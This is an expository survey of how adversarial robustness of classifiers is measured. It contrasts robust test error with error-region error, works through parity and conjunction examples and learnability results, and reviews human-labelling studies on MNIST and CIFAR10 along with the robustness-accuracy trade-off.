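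## Judging a perturbed input by its own true label

Error-region error compares the prediction h(x') with c(x'), the true label of the perturbed input x'. The argument for it assumes that every input the attacker may submit has a correct label, that the classifier's job is to give that label, and that an attack succeeds only if the classifier fails to do so. A successful attack therefore requires h(x') ≠ c(x'). A classifier that matches c everywhere must then have zero error under attack at every radius, and any measure that gives it a positive error counts correct predictions as errors.

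Diochnos and colleagues use error-region error as their default for this reason. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also starts from the idea that the true labeling function can have no adversarial perturbation, so finding one shows that the classifier is imperfect. Its definition is narrower because the perturbation must also preserve the true label. If a perturbation changes the true label and the classifier still predicts the old one, the classifier makes an error-region error, but the perturbation is not adversarial under this definition.

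The second premise does not fit every task. A machine that reads postcodes should recover the digit the sender wrote, even if a smudge has made a 3 look exactly like an 8. The right answer is then the original label c(x), so robust test error is the appropriate measure. The first premise can fail too, since some inputs may have no correct label.

### A true function that fails on every input

Parity functions show how far robust test error can depart from the argument above. A parity function computes whether the sum of certain bits in a string is odd. If the relevant bits are the first, second and fourth, the string 1011 has a sum of 2, which is even. Flipping any one of those three bits makes the sum odd. In every string, flipping one relevant bit changes the sum from even to odd or from odd to even.

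Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* that the true parity function has a robust test error of 100% against itself as soon as the attacker may flip one bit. The flip changes both the right answer and the function's prediction, but robust test error compares the new prediction with the old answer. Gourdeau (2023) adds in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* that a classifier that always answers "even" has a robust test error of only 50% on uniformly random strings. Error-region error, by contrast, is 0% for the true function and 100% for the constant one, because every string is at most one flip away from a string with an odd total.

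Parity is an extreme case, but the same reversal occurs for monotone conjunctions, which label a string positive when every bit on a list is 1. If the true rule lists three bits, one random string in eight is positive. With one flip, the attacker can change the true label of the positive strings and of the three in eight that have exactly one 0 among the listed bits. The true rule's robust test error is therefore 50%, while a classifier that always answers "negative" gets 12.5%. Gourdeau proves that the always-negative classifier has lower robust test error than the true rule for every monotone conjunction.

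The two measures also favor different classifiers as the radius grows. Once the attacker can turn any string into any other, only a constant classifier can have robust test error below 100%. Error-region error is then zero for a classifier that labels every string correctly and 100% for every other classifier, even one that is wrong on a single string.

Gourdeau and colleagues call the two criteria "constant in the ball" and "exact in the ball". Some stored copies of their paper misprint the constant-in-the-ball condition. It should read h(z) ≠ c(x), where z is the modified input and x is the original.

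### When the learned rule is too long

When the classifier is imperfect, an error can be much closer than a changed decision, as the earlier example with rules of 10 and 100 bits showed. Diochnos and colleagues derive general results for monotone conjunctions on uniformly random strings. If the learned rule lists |h| bits, the average number of flips needed to change its decision is

|h|/2 + 2^(−|h|)

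The first term is the average number of listed bits that are 0, and the small second term covers the rare strings that are already positive. If the two rules differ, however, the attacker needs at most 1 + min(|h|, |c|) flips to cause an error, where |c| is the number of bits in the true rule.

Suppose the true rule lists 3 bits and the learned rule lists 20, including those 3. Changing the decision takes about 10 flips on average. Reaching an error takes at most 4. Up to 3 flips make the true label positive, and one more is needed if the learned rule's 17 extra bits are all 1. That case is so rare that the average number of flips to reach an error is almost exactly 1.5.

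The full comparison for this pair of rules is as follows.

| Flips allowed | Prediction-change error | Robust test error | Error-region error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.002% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 12.8% | 100% |
| 10 | 59% | 61% | 100% |

With four flips, the attacker can make the learned rule wrong on every string, but robust test error has barely changed from its starting value. In nearly all of these errors, the attacker changes the string's true label and the classifier doesn't change its prediction to match.

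Diochnos and colleagues also measured these distances for FIND-S, which starts from a rule containing every bit. They used 100-bit strings and 7,232 training examples, and averaged over 500 runs for each length of the true rule. When the true rule had 20 bits or more, fewer than one string in a million was positive, so the training examples almost never included one and FIND-S kept all 100 bits. The average distance to a changed decision was then about 50 flips, and the distance to a prediction that differed from the original label was nearly the same. The average distance to the error region was about half the length of the true rule, or 10 flips for a 20-bit rule. Test error was below 0.01%, so it did not reveal how close the error region was.

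FIND-S learned true rules of up to 8 bits exactly, so no attack can cause an error in those cases. An attacker can still change the decision of an 8-bit rule with 4 flips on average.

A second algorithm produced much smaller differences. It searches only among short rules, with at most 8 bits at the accuracy Diochnos and colleagues chose, so the learned rule was never longer than the true one. For true rules of 20 bits or more, the three distances were almost equal. How misleading the other measures are therefore depends on the kind of mistake a learning algorithm tends to make, which a tester may not know in advance.

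### Why errors lie close to random strings

The same paper contains the bound mentioned earlier, which applies to all classifiers of random n-bit strings. Flipping about 1.17√n bits, or 117 bits in a string of 10,000, raises the error-region error from 1% to 50%.

The proof treats the error region as a set of strings and bounds how quickly it grows when every string within r flips of it is added. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the sets with the smallest boundary for their size, shows that no set with the same probability grows more slowly than a ball, such as the set of all strings with at most k ones. An error region of this shape is therefore the attacker's worst case.

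For a ball, the calculation is short. The number of ones in a random string of 10,000 bits is approximately normal, with mean 5,000 and standard deviation √10000/2 = 50. A ball that contains 1% of all strings must stop about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at roughly 4,883 ones. Each flip can remove one 1, so an attacker with 117 flips can reach this ball from any string with up to 5,000 ones, which is half of them. In general, raising the error from μ to μ' takes about

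√n · (Φ⁻¹(μ') − Φ⁻¹(μ)) / 2

flips, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Reducing the initial error to one in a million only increases the requirement for 50% from 117 flips to about 238. These figures are limits for large n. A version that holds for every n has the constant 1.52 in place of 1.17, or 152 flips for 10,000 bits.

Mahloujifar and colleagues extend the argument to other distributions without needing to know the slowest-growing shape. They assume concentration of measure, which means that nearly all points lie close to any set containing at least half of the probability. Suppose the error region has a probability of 1% and more than half of all points are far from it. By concentration, nearly all points are close to those far points, but the points in the error region are not, and 1% is too much probability to be an exception. So at least half of all points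 must be near the error region, and applying concentration to that half shows that nearly all points are near it. This argument covers any distribution whose n entries are independent. The number of changes needed again grows like √n, though with worse constants.

Neither theorem applies to a perfect classifier, which has no error region to expand. Both prove that errors exist, but not that an attacker could find them with realistic computing power. They also do not guarantee that the modified input keeps its true label, so some of the errors may occur because the true label changed and the classifier's output did not.

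Natural images may not satisfy the theorems' assumptions. Pixels are not independent coin flips, and Diochnos and colleagues state that their results do not cover images. The exponentially shrinking image classes that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured also differ greatly from the spread-out distributions in the theorems. They cite an earlier result that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is confined in roughly this way. But confinement is not sufficient, since two tightly confined classes can still lie next to each other. Neither the bound nor the measurements therefore establish whether errors near photographs can be avoided.

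### What examples cannot teach

To achieve low test error, a learner only has to be correct where the data usually lie. Low error-region error also requires it to be correct throughout the surrounding region, even at inputs that never occur without an attacker.

Gourdeau and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two "dictators", functions that copy a single bit of the input. The true labels come from either the function that copies the first bit or the one that copies the second. The two bits are always equal in the data, so the functions agree on every example and no amount of data can distinguish them. Either one has zero test error. But if the attacker flips the first bit of 11… to get 01…, the first function labels the result 0 and the second labels it 1. Whatever label the learned classifier gives this input, it is wrong under one of the two possible true functions. The attacker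 can create such a disagreement from every input, so the classifier's error-region errors under the two functions add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

This result extends to an impossibility theorem. Many guarantees in ordinary learning theory are distribution-free, meaning that they hold whatever distribution the inputs come from. Against an attacker who can flip just one bit, no such guarantee is possible for error-region error if the number of examples grows only polynomially in n. The only exceptions are trivial cases with at most two candidate truths that disagree on every input, so that one example identifies the correct one.

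Gourdeau contrasts this with work by Montasser and colleagues, who obtained distribution-free guarantees for robust test error when some classifier can achieve a robust test error of zero. Under robust test error, every permitted replacement inherits the label of the original, so a learner can add the replacements to the training set without obtaining new labels. It cannot do this under error-region error, because the replacements' labels are unknown.

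The dictator example relies on an odd distribution, so the resulting failure may not matter. If a medical record lists a patient's height twice, an attacker who alters one entry creates a record that describes no possible patient. Gourdeau concedes that requiring a correct answer for such a record may be unfair. The later theorems therefore use log-Lipschitz distributions, in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor. This condition rules out duplicated entries but allows some dependence between bits.

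Learning has limits even under the uniform distribution, which belongs to this family. For monotone conjunctions, Gourdeau and colleagues show that learning with polynomially many examples is possible if the attacker's number of flips grows no faster than log n, and impossible if it grows faster. The impossibility proof again uses two possible true rules that are hard to tell apart from a sample. Suppose the attacker has 10 flips and the true rule is one of two conjunctions of 20 bits each, with no bits in common. Each is positive on about one string in a million. With probability 91%, a sample of 50,000 strings contains no positive example of either rule, so the sample doesn't reveal which rule is true. Yet for about 83% of random strings, 10 flips can produce a string that satisfies exactly one of the rules. When the sample has no positive examples, any learned classifier therefore has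 an error-region error of at least 41%, averaged over the two rules.

Gourdeau later showed that the number of examples required grows at a rate close to 4 to the power of the number of flips. Learning succeeds against weaker attackers whether the true rule is short or long. If it is short, positive examples are common enough for the learner to find the rule exactly. If it is long, the attacker usually can't set all of the rule's bits to 1, so "negative" remains the right answer for nearly every input the attacker can reach.

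The bound by Diochnos and colleagues takes a classifier with a given error and shows that about √n flips magnify that error, whereas the learning result shows that attackers limited to far fewer flips can already prevent a learner from finding a good classifier. But parity functions, which seemed impossible to learn under robust test error, are easy to learn under error-region error. Under log-Lipschitz distributions, a learner can identify the true parity function exactly from random examples, so its error-region error is zero even if the attacker can flip every bit.

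### Letting the learner ask for labels

One remedy for the missing information is to let the learner make membership queries, which return the true label of any input it chooses. For monotone conjunctions, the learner starts from the string of all 1s, which is always positive, and queries the label after changing one bit at a time to 0. If the label becomes negative, that bit belongs to the rule. After n queries, the learner knows the whole rule, so no attack can cause an error.

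Judging a perturbed input by its own true label assumes that someone can supply that label. In a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang, an algorithm generated its own queries about handwritten characters, and the images often looked meaningless to the people who had to label them. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) therefore restricts the learner to querying inputs close to real examples.

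That restriction removes most of the benefit in this setting. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues prove in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) that, for conjunctions on uniformly random strings, the total number of examples and local queries must still grow exponentially with the number of bits the attacker can flip. The learner can change only a few bits in each query and doesn't know which ones matter, so almost every answer is "negative".

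They then consider the more powerful local equivalence query. The learner submits a classifier and a training example, and learns whether the classifier agrees with the true labels everywhere within a certain radius of that example. If not, the learner receives an input that the classifier gets wrong.

The radius of these queries has to match the attacker's. Suppose the attacker can flip 3 bits, the queries can reach only inputs within 2 flips of the data, and every input in the data is the string of all 0s. The true rule might be that an input is positive exactly when its first three bits are 1, or exactly when its first four are. Every input within 2 flips of the data is negative under both rules, so no query can tell them apart. But the attacker can submit 1110…0, which is positive under the first rule and negative under the second.

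With equal radii, learning is possible for any distribution. For conjunctions, which may now also require some bits to be 0, the learner starts with a rule containing all 2n possible requirements for n bits. This rule is too strict, so every counterexample is a positive input that the rule labels negative. Each one lets the learner delete at least one requirement. For 100 bits, 1,129 random examples and at most 1,329 queries are enough to reduce the error-region error to 10% with 95% confidence.

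Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that an attack program that finds inputs where h(z) ≠ c(z) could imperfectly replace these queries, making the method a form of adversarial training. But the program would need access to c(z).

### The problem of unknown labels

The main objection to error-region error is that the true label c(x') is rarely known, and the number of labels needed for testing grows quickly with the radius. Checking every string within two bit flips of a single 100-bit input requires 5,051 labels, and checking every string within four flips requires about 4.1 million. For real-valued inputs, the ball contains infinitely many points, and Gourdeau and colleagues note that it is unclear how to evaluate the measure even with unlimited membership queries.

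A perturbed input may have no true label. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) takes the true label to be the one a human would give, and adds an extra label for irrelevant or nonsensical inputs. It counts x' as an adversarial example only if x and x' belong to the same meaningful class. A record with two different heights therefore doesn't have to be assigned to a meaningful class, but someone still has to decide which inputs are meaningful. Diochnos and colleagues mention a study with images so confusing that people could plausibly answer "I do not know".

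Diochnos and colleagues reply that defining an error is separate from estimating it. If we can't compute error-region error, we may approximate it with robust test error or prediction-change error, but we should not redefine an error as whatever is easy to measure. Ordinary test error also estimates something nobody can observe directly, the error rate on new inputs. The definition can also be useful when the error can't be measured. The learning algorithm for monotone conjunctions has a guarantee on its error-region error, although it never computes that error.

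The analogy with test error is incomplete. Sampling theory limits how far test error is likely to be from the true error rate, and a larger test set narrows the gap. No amount of data does this for robust test error as an estimate of error-region error. The gap depends on how often the attacker can change the true label. For any test input whose permitted replacements all share its label, the two criteria agree, so

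|robust test error − error-region error| ≤ share of inputs whose true label can change within S(x)

If the true label can change for 2% of test inputs, the two measures differ by at most two percentage points. The reply is therefore useful only when this share is small. Gourdeau similarly holds that robust test error suits problems in which the classes are far apart, such as photographs of boats and dogs, while error-region error suits problems in which many inputs lie near the boundary between classes.

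### What human labels make measurable

In artificial problems such as the concentric spheres, a formula gives the true label, so a tester can check every input an attack finds. For photographs or text, people can label the inputs an attack returns, which is far less work than labelling everything in S(x).

Suppose a classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 unmodified test images, and an attack changes its prediction to something other than the recorded label on another 400. The robust test error is then at least 45%. The tester asks people to label a random 100 of the 400 modified images. Their labels differ from the classifier's predictions on 90 images and match on 10. About 360 of the 400 are therefore real errors, and the error-region error is at least about 41%, give or take two or three percentage points for the sampling.

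This figure is a lower bound. The attack may have missed errors near the other images. It also searched only for predictions that differ from the original label, so it ignored images whose true label had changed while the prediction stayed the same. In the example with rules of 3 and 20 bits, nearly all the errors were of that kind. To find them, the tester has to look for changes that alter people's answers but not the classifier's, and an attack that follows only the classifier's scores does not steer toward such changes.

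## Perturbations that change the true label

Without truth proximity, robust test error can count right answers as errors and wrong answers as correct. How much this matters depends on how often the true label changes within the radii researchers use.

### Classifiers that miss a real change

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for a modified input whose true label has changed while the classifier's prediction has not. The researchers made such inputs with an invertible network, which can be run backwards to turn its internal values into an image. Some of those values are the class scores, and the rest don't affect the predicted label. They combined the scores from one image with the remaining values from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked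 like the second one but received exactly the same class probabilities as the first. A search using the gradient of the scores gave similar results on a conventional network.

These changes had no size limit. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* also uses very large changes: *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) shows objects dissolving into colour noise while the network keeps its label with almost full confidence. Tramèr and colleagues point out that without a limit, the attack can be trivial. To attack a picture of an 8, one could submit any unmodified digit that the classifier happens to misread as an 8. They therefore start from a correctly classified input and require

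h(x') = h(x), c(x') ≠ c(x) and ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε

They also require x' to belong to some other recognisable class, which rules out noise.

The task with two concentric spheres shows why a tester has to look for both kinds of failure. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, consider a classifier that ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates and judges a point by the length of the other 490. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by enlarging only the ignored coordinates. This changes its true label, but the classifier still predicts "inner". For a typical point, the change has length 0.7. The attacker can also move a point along the outer sphere until the classifier wrongly predicts "inner". A search for changed predictions finds the second failure but misses the first.

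### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues measured how often small changes alter the true label of MNIST digits. For each test digit, their program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training digits from other classes to find a close match. For the ℓ∞ version, it moved every pixel's value towards the match's by up to 0.3 or 0.4. For the ℓ0 version, it grouped the pixels that differed most into clusters and tried copying only some of them. The researchers chose among the results using a generative model, which scores how plausible an image is as a given digit. The successful ℓ0 images differed from the originals in 25.9 of 784 pixels on average. One researcher also altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor.

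Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a label that differed from the original.

| Permitted change | New label, automatic attack | New label, altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 25 pixels | 55% | not reported |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The 55% and 21% may be slightly too high for the 70% rule. The 2019 paper gives the same percentages in a table, but its text reports 48 and 14 images out of 100 under that rule. The higher figures probably count every image whose most common answer was new. Either way, truth proximity fails often at these radii, and at 0.4 a person with an image editor could violate it for most digits.

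The next table compares ordinary robust accuracy, which uses the original labels, with the share of successfully relabelled images on which the classifier's label matched the one people gave. The Binary-ABS classifier rounds pixels to black or white.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy, radius 0.3 | Agreement with people, radius 0.3 | Robust accuracy, radius 0.4 | Agreement with people, radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
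| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Trained against ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Trained against ℓ2 changes of 2 | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% |

The robust classifiers usually kept the old label when people changed theirs. The samples are small, with new labels for only 21 automatic images at radius 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. The choice of undefended network also matters. The one in the 2019 paper agreed with people on none of the images at radius 0.3, so it did no better than the robust classifiers there.

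A more controlled comparison used one network design and varied the training radius from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often on the relabelled images. Training at 0.2 was enough to make a network agree with people less often than an undefended one on images made at 0.3 or 0.4.

Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended one. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that no method at the time improved robustness to invariance-based examples while preserving robustness to ordinary adversarial examples.

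### A certificate for a wrong answer

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a classifier whose developers had proved that, for at least 87% of MNIST test digits, it predicts the recorded label for every image within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images at that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%.

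The proof of stability correctly establishes that h(x') = y for every x' in S(x), whatever x' shows. If y is 3 and S(x) contains an image that people would call a 5, the proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly call that image a 3.

If the hand-altered digits are representative, a person can change the true label of about 88% of test digits within the radius. The certificate covers at least 87% of test digits, so at least about 75% are in both groups. The classifier's robust test error is at most 13%, but its error-region error is at least about 75%.

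Such a classifier can still do well on the test set because MNIST contains few images like the altered ones. The digits are centred and nearly black and white, so a feature can predict the label without determining which digit the image shows. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and is robust to ℓ∞ changes of 0.4.

They also construct a simple example. The true label is the sign of a first feature, which is either +1/2 or −1/2. A second feature is either +1 or −1 and has the same sign as the first in, say, 99% of the data. A classifier that uses only the second feature has a test error of 1%, ignoring label noise. An attacker limited to an ℓ∞ change of 0.99 cannot flip the second feature's sign, so the robust test error is also 1%. But the attacker can flip the first feature's sign, and with it the true label, on every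 input, so the error-region error is 100%.

### Photographs at the usual radius

The MNIST results do not show how often truth proximity fails for photographs, because a radius of 0.3 or 0.4 is about ten times the common CIFAR10 limit of 8/255, or 0.03. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence at that limit. Its best network labelled 93.68% of unmodified CIFAR10 images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 images the network got wrong.

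The human participants gave the original label to about 64% of these images on average. GPT-4 managed 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, usually because the image now seemed to show a different object. The others showed no clear object. Which images one excludes determines the ceiling on robust accuracy:

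| Images counted as unanswerable | Share of the test set | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Most people made the network's mistake | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All invalid images | 7.3% | 92.7% |
| All images that the average participant got wrong | 9.5% | 90.5% |

The bottom row assumes that people would correctly label the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. It also includes mistakes that the attack did not cause. Participants did about 25% worse on the attacked images than on the unmodified versions, so they must have misread some unmodified images too. Such mistakes account for roughly 3 to 4 of the 9.5 percentage points.

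These are ceilings for a classifier that answers as people do. A classifier can exceed them by keeping the original label when people would change theirs, so a score above the ceiling is a warning sign. At radius 0.4 on MNIST, the hand-altered images imply a ceiling of about 12%, yet the certified classifier is guaranteed at least 87%. The CIFAR10 ceilings could be too high, because AutoAttack did not look for images that change only people's answers.

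Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar limit by training networks of many sizes on varying amounts of synthetic data and fitting curves to the results. The curves level off near 90% even with unlimited data and computing power. The agreement with the human figure is suggestive, but the curves extrapolate from one family of networks and one approach to training, and the human figure comes from three members of the research team.

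Changed labels explain only a minority of current failures. Of the 2,629 images the network got wrong, 1,902 (72%) were still valid. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the same network as first in the CIFAR10 ranking on RobustBench. Its robust accuracy of 73.71% is nearly 17 percentage points below the lowest of the three ceilings.

### When robust networks mislead people

How often an attack changes the true label depends partly on the network under attack. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed attacked photographs to people for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. When the attack targeted a standard network, people's answers barely changed. When it targeted a network trained to resist ℓ2 changes of up to 3, about 90% of answers differed from the original category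 at an ℓ2 distance of 30. Attacks aimed at a particular category made people choose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Showing the images for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference. These results suggest that attacks on more robust networks will produce more images whose true label has changed. They do not show that truth proximity fails at 3, because the distance of 30 is ten times the training radius.

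*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports an anecdotal case at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Fort's defence combines predictions from several resolutions of an image. Other researchers had reduced its accuracy to near zero, but their code let the changes build up over 20 rounds to as much as 160/255. With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. He showed a lecture audience two successfully attacked images and a short list of labels, and the audience agreed with the classifier that a house was a road and the sea was a mountain. Fort argues that such cases should not automatically count as failures, though two images chosen by the defence's developer do not show how common they are.

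A tester also cannot assume that the true label has changed whenever a robust network changes its answer. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each labeled differently by two of four robust classifiers, and asked people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time. Their average had to be 50% because two classifiers disagreed on every picture, but none did noticeably better than the others. More informatively, 17 other robust classifiers agreed with people on 67.3% of choices, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%. The pictures were not small changes to existing photographs, so these figures do not imply a ceiling on robust accuracy at any perturbation radius.

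### Excluding changes to the true label

An obvious repair is to keep the original label in the formula but remove every replacement that changes the truth:

label-preserving robust error = (1/n) · Σᵢ max { 1[h(x') ≠ yᵢ] : x' ∈ S(xᵢ) and c(x') = c(xᵢ) }

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) excludes such replacements in a similar way. This gives the attacker fewer options, so the resulting error cannot exceed robust test error. It also cannot exceed error-region error, because every mistake included in it is also a mistake under the modified input's own label.

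Calculating label-preserving robust accuracy requires the true label c(x') of each modified input. Bartoldson and colleagues approximate it by dropping the 727 images that the attack made invalid, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. An exact calculation would keep those images and test whether any valid change to each one causes an error. If AutoAttack found every error, label-preserving robust accuracy is at least 73.71%. It is at most 80.98%, which it would reach if no valid change to any of the 727 images caused an error.

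### Consistent attacks on linear classifiers

For linear classifiers, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, can calculate a stricter version exactly. They assume that the true label depends on a target score g(x). A change δ is a consistent attack if it changes the classifier's decision and leaves the target score exactly the same, so that g(x + δ) = g(x). They then define three errors:

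- Robust error is the usual robust test error, with any change in S(x) allowed.
- Consistent robust error allows only changes that preserve the target score.
- Consistent boundary error also requires the classifier to be right before the attack.

Each definition adds a restriction to the one above it, so

consistent boundary error ≤ consistent robust error ≤ robust error

Keeping the score fixed is stricter than keeping the label. If positive scores mean a positive label, a perturbation that lowers the score from 3 to 1 preserves the label but does not count as consistent. So when the score determines the label, label-preserving robust error lies between consistent robust error and robust error. Vilucchio and colleagues fix the score because they also consider random labels. If an input with a certain score is positive 70% of the time, it has no single label to preserve, but keeping its score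 fixed keeps that probability at 70%.

Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose the true score is w·x with w = (1, 0), so the true boundary is the vertical line where the first coordinate is 0. The model's score is v·x with v = (0.8, 0.6). A consistent attack must have w·δ = 0, so it can only move the input vertically, parallel to the true boundary. Such a move affects the model's score only through the part of v that is orthogonal to w, which is v⊥ = (0, 0.6). Under an ℓ2 limit, the score can move by at most ε‖v⊥‖ = 0.6ε. A consistent attack therefore exists exactly when

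ε‖v⊥‖ ≥ |v·x|

where |v·x| is the score margin, the distance of the model's score from zero. An unrestricted attacker can move straight towards the model's boundary and needs only ε‖v‖ ≥ |v·x|.

The table gives the smallest sufficient radius, apart from ties, for two inputs with a true label of "positive" and a model score of 0.2.

| Input | Any change | Change that keeps the true label | Change that keeps the true score |
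|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| (0.1, 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The shortest attack on (1, −1) moves it to (0.84, −1.12). The true label is still positive, so this is a real error, but the true score has fallen from 1 to 0.84 and the attack is not consistent. The shortest attack on (0.1, 0.2) moves it to (−0.06, 0.08), where the true label is negative and the model's new answer is right.

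If both coordinates follow independent standard normal distributions and the radius is 0.5, the errors are:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Test error | 20.5% |
| Consistent boundary error | 13.6% |
| Consistent robust error | 34.1% |
| Label-preserving robust error | 43.1% |
| Robust test error | 44.4% |

In this example, excluding changes to the true label lowers the error by 1.3 percentage points, while excluding changes to the true score lowers it by more than 10 points. So a consistent robust error can be low because it excludes many attacks that preserve the label.

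As the model's weights turn towards the true weights, v⊥ shrinks and consistent attacks need a larger radius. If v has length 1 and its first entry is 0.99, v⊥ has length 0.14, and an input with a score margin of 0.2 requires a radius of 1.42. When the weights align perfectly, v⊥ is zero and no consistent attack exists at any radius. Robust test error is still 38.3% at radius 0.5, all of it from perturbations that change the true label and for which the model correctly changes its prediction.

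Near-perfect alignment offers less protection in high dimensions. Suppose inputs are normally distributed with a typical length of 1, the model's alignment with the truth is 0.99, and the attacker may make an ℓ2 change of 0.1. A consistent attack exists for 11% of inputs in 100 dimensions and 84% in 10,000. Vilucchio and colleagues find that as more training data improves the alignment, consistent robust error falls faster than robust error. But in their main setting, even the best possible learning method does not reach perfect alignment with a finite amount of data per dimension.

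### What the repair leaves out

The repair stops counting false errors against a correct classifier, but it still doesn't count an error when a classifier misses a real change of label. The earlier example with six inputs and a radius of 1 shows both effects.

| Classifier | Robust test error | Label-preserving robust error | Error-region error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive above 0, which is the truth | 2 | 0 | 0 |
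| Positive above 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Always positive | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The perfect classifier now gets a perfect score. But each of the other two classifiers has one input that counts as a failure only under error-region error, because perturbing it can change the true label without changing the prediction.

The certified digit classifier also benefits from this omission. Its label-preserving robust accuracy is at least 87%, because the certificate covers every image in S(x), including those that keep their true label. This measure excludes the hand-altered digits that people relabelled, nearly all of which the classifier got wrong. To detect that failure, a tester has to report invariance-based errors separately or use error-region error.

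## Whether robustness costs accuracy

Networks trained to withstand perturbations usually label fewer unmodified photographs correctly. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained a separate CIFAR10 network for each of three ℓ∞ radii, and accuracy on unmodified photographs fell as the radius grew.

| Radius in training and attack | Accuracy on unmodified images | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the standard network |
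|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 92.20% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

On MNIST, training at a radius of 0.1 gave an accuracy of 99.36%, compared with 99.31% for standard training. At a radius of 0.3, accuracy fell to 97.37%.

The cost could come from the data, from the training method, or from a criterion that counts correct predictions as errors.

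### A problem where the trade-off is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, x₁, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

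An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. This moves their means to −0.03y, where they would be if the label were reversed. The sign of the average is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so the attacker can't flip it.

The same attack limits every classifier, because the attacked inputs look just like unmodified inputs with the opposite label. Let u be the classifier's error rate on unmodified inputs whose strong feature agrees with the label, and v its error rate on those whose strong feature disagrees. Its test error is

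τ = p·u + (1 − p)·v

Consider an attacked input with label +1 and strong feature +1. Its weak features now follow the distribution for label −1, so it looks like an unmodified input with label −1 and a misleading strong feature. The classifier answers +1 on such inputs only when it makes a mistake. Averaged over both labels, it is therefore right on attacked inputs of this type with probability v. By the same argument, it is right with probability u when the strong feature disagrees with the label. Its accuracy under attack is

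p·v + (1 − p)·u ≤ (p/(1 − p)) · τ

The inequality holds because p is at least 1/2, so 1 − p is no larger than p²/(1 − p). At p = 0.95 and τ = 0.01, the bound is 19 × 0.01, or 19%. With the same p, a classifier with 96% accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. At 95% accuracy the bound is 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves it. More training data can't help, because the argument covers every classifier.

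However, the size of the constraint set matters. If the attacker could change each feature by only η/2, the sign of the weak features' average would still be right 93% of the time.

### Does the attack change the most probable label?

For any input x, the definition of the problem gives the log-odds of the two labels:

ln( Pr[y = +1 | x] / Pr[y = −1 | x] ) = x₁ · ln(p/(1 − p)) + 2η · Σⱼ xⱼ

where the sum runs over the weak features. With the numbers above, the strong feature contributes +2.9 or −2.9. For inputs labelled +1, the weak features contribute 18 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. After the attack they contribute −18 on average. The most probable label changes on about 99.4% of inputs.

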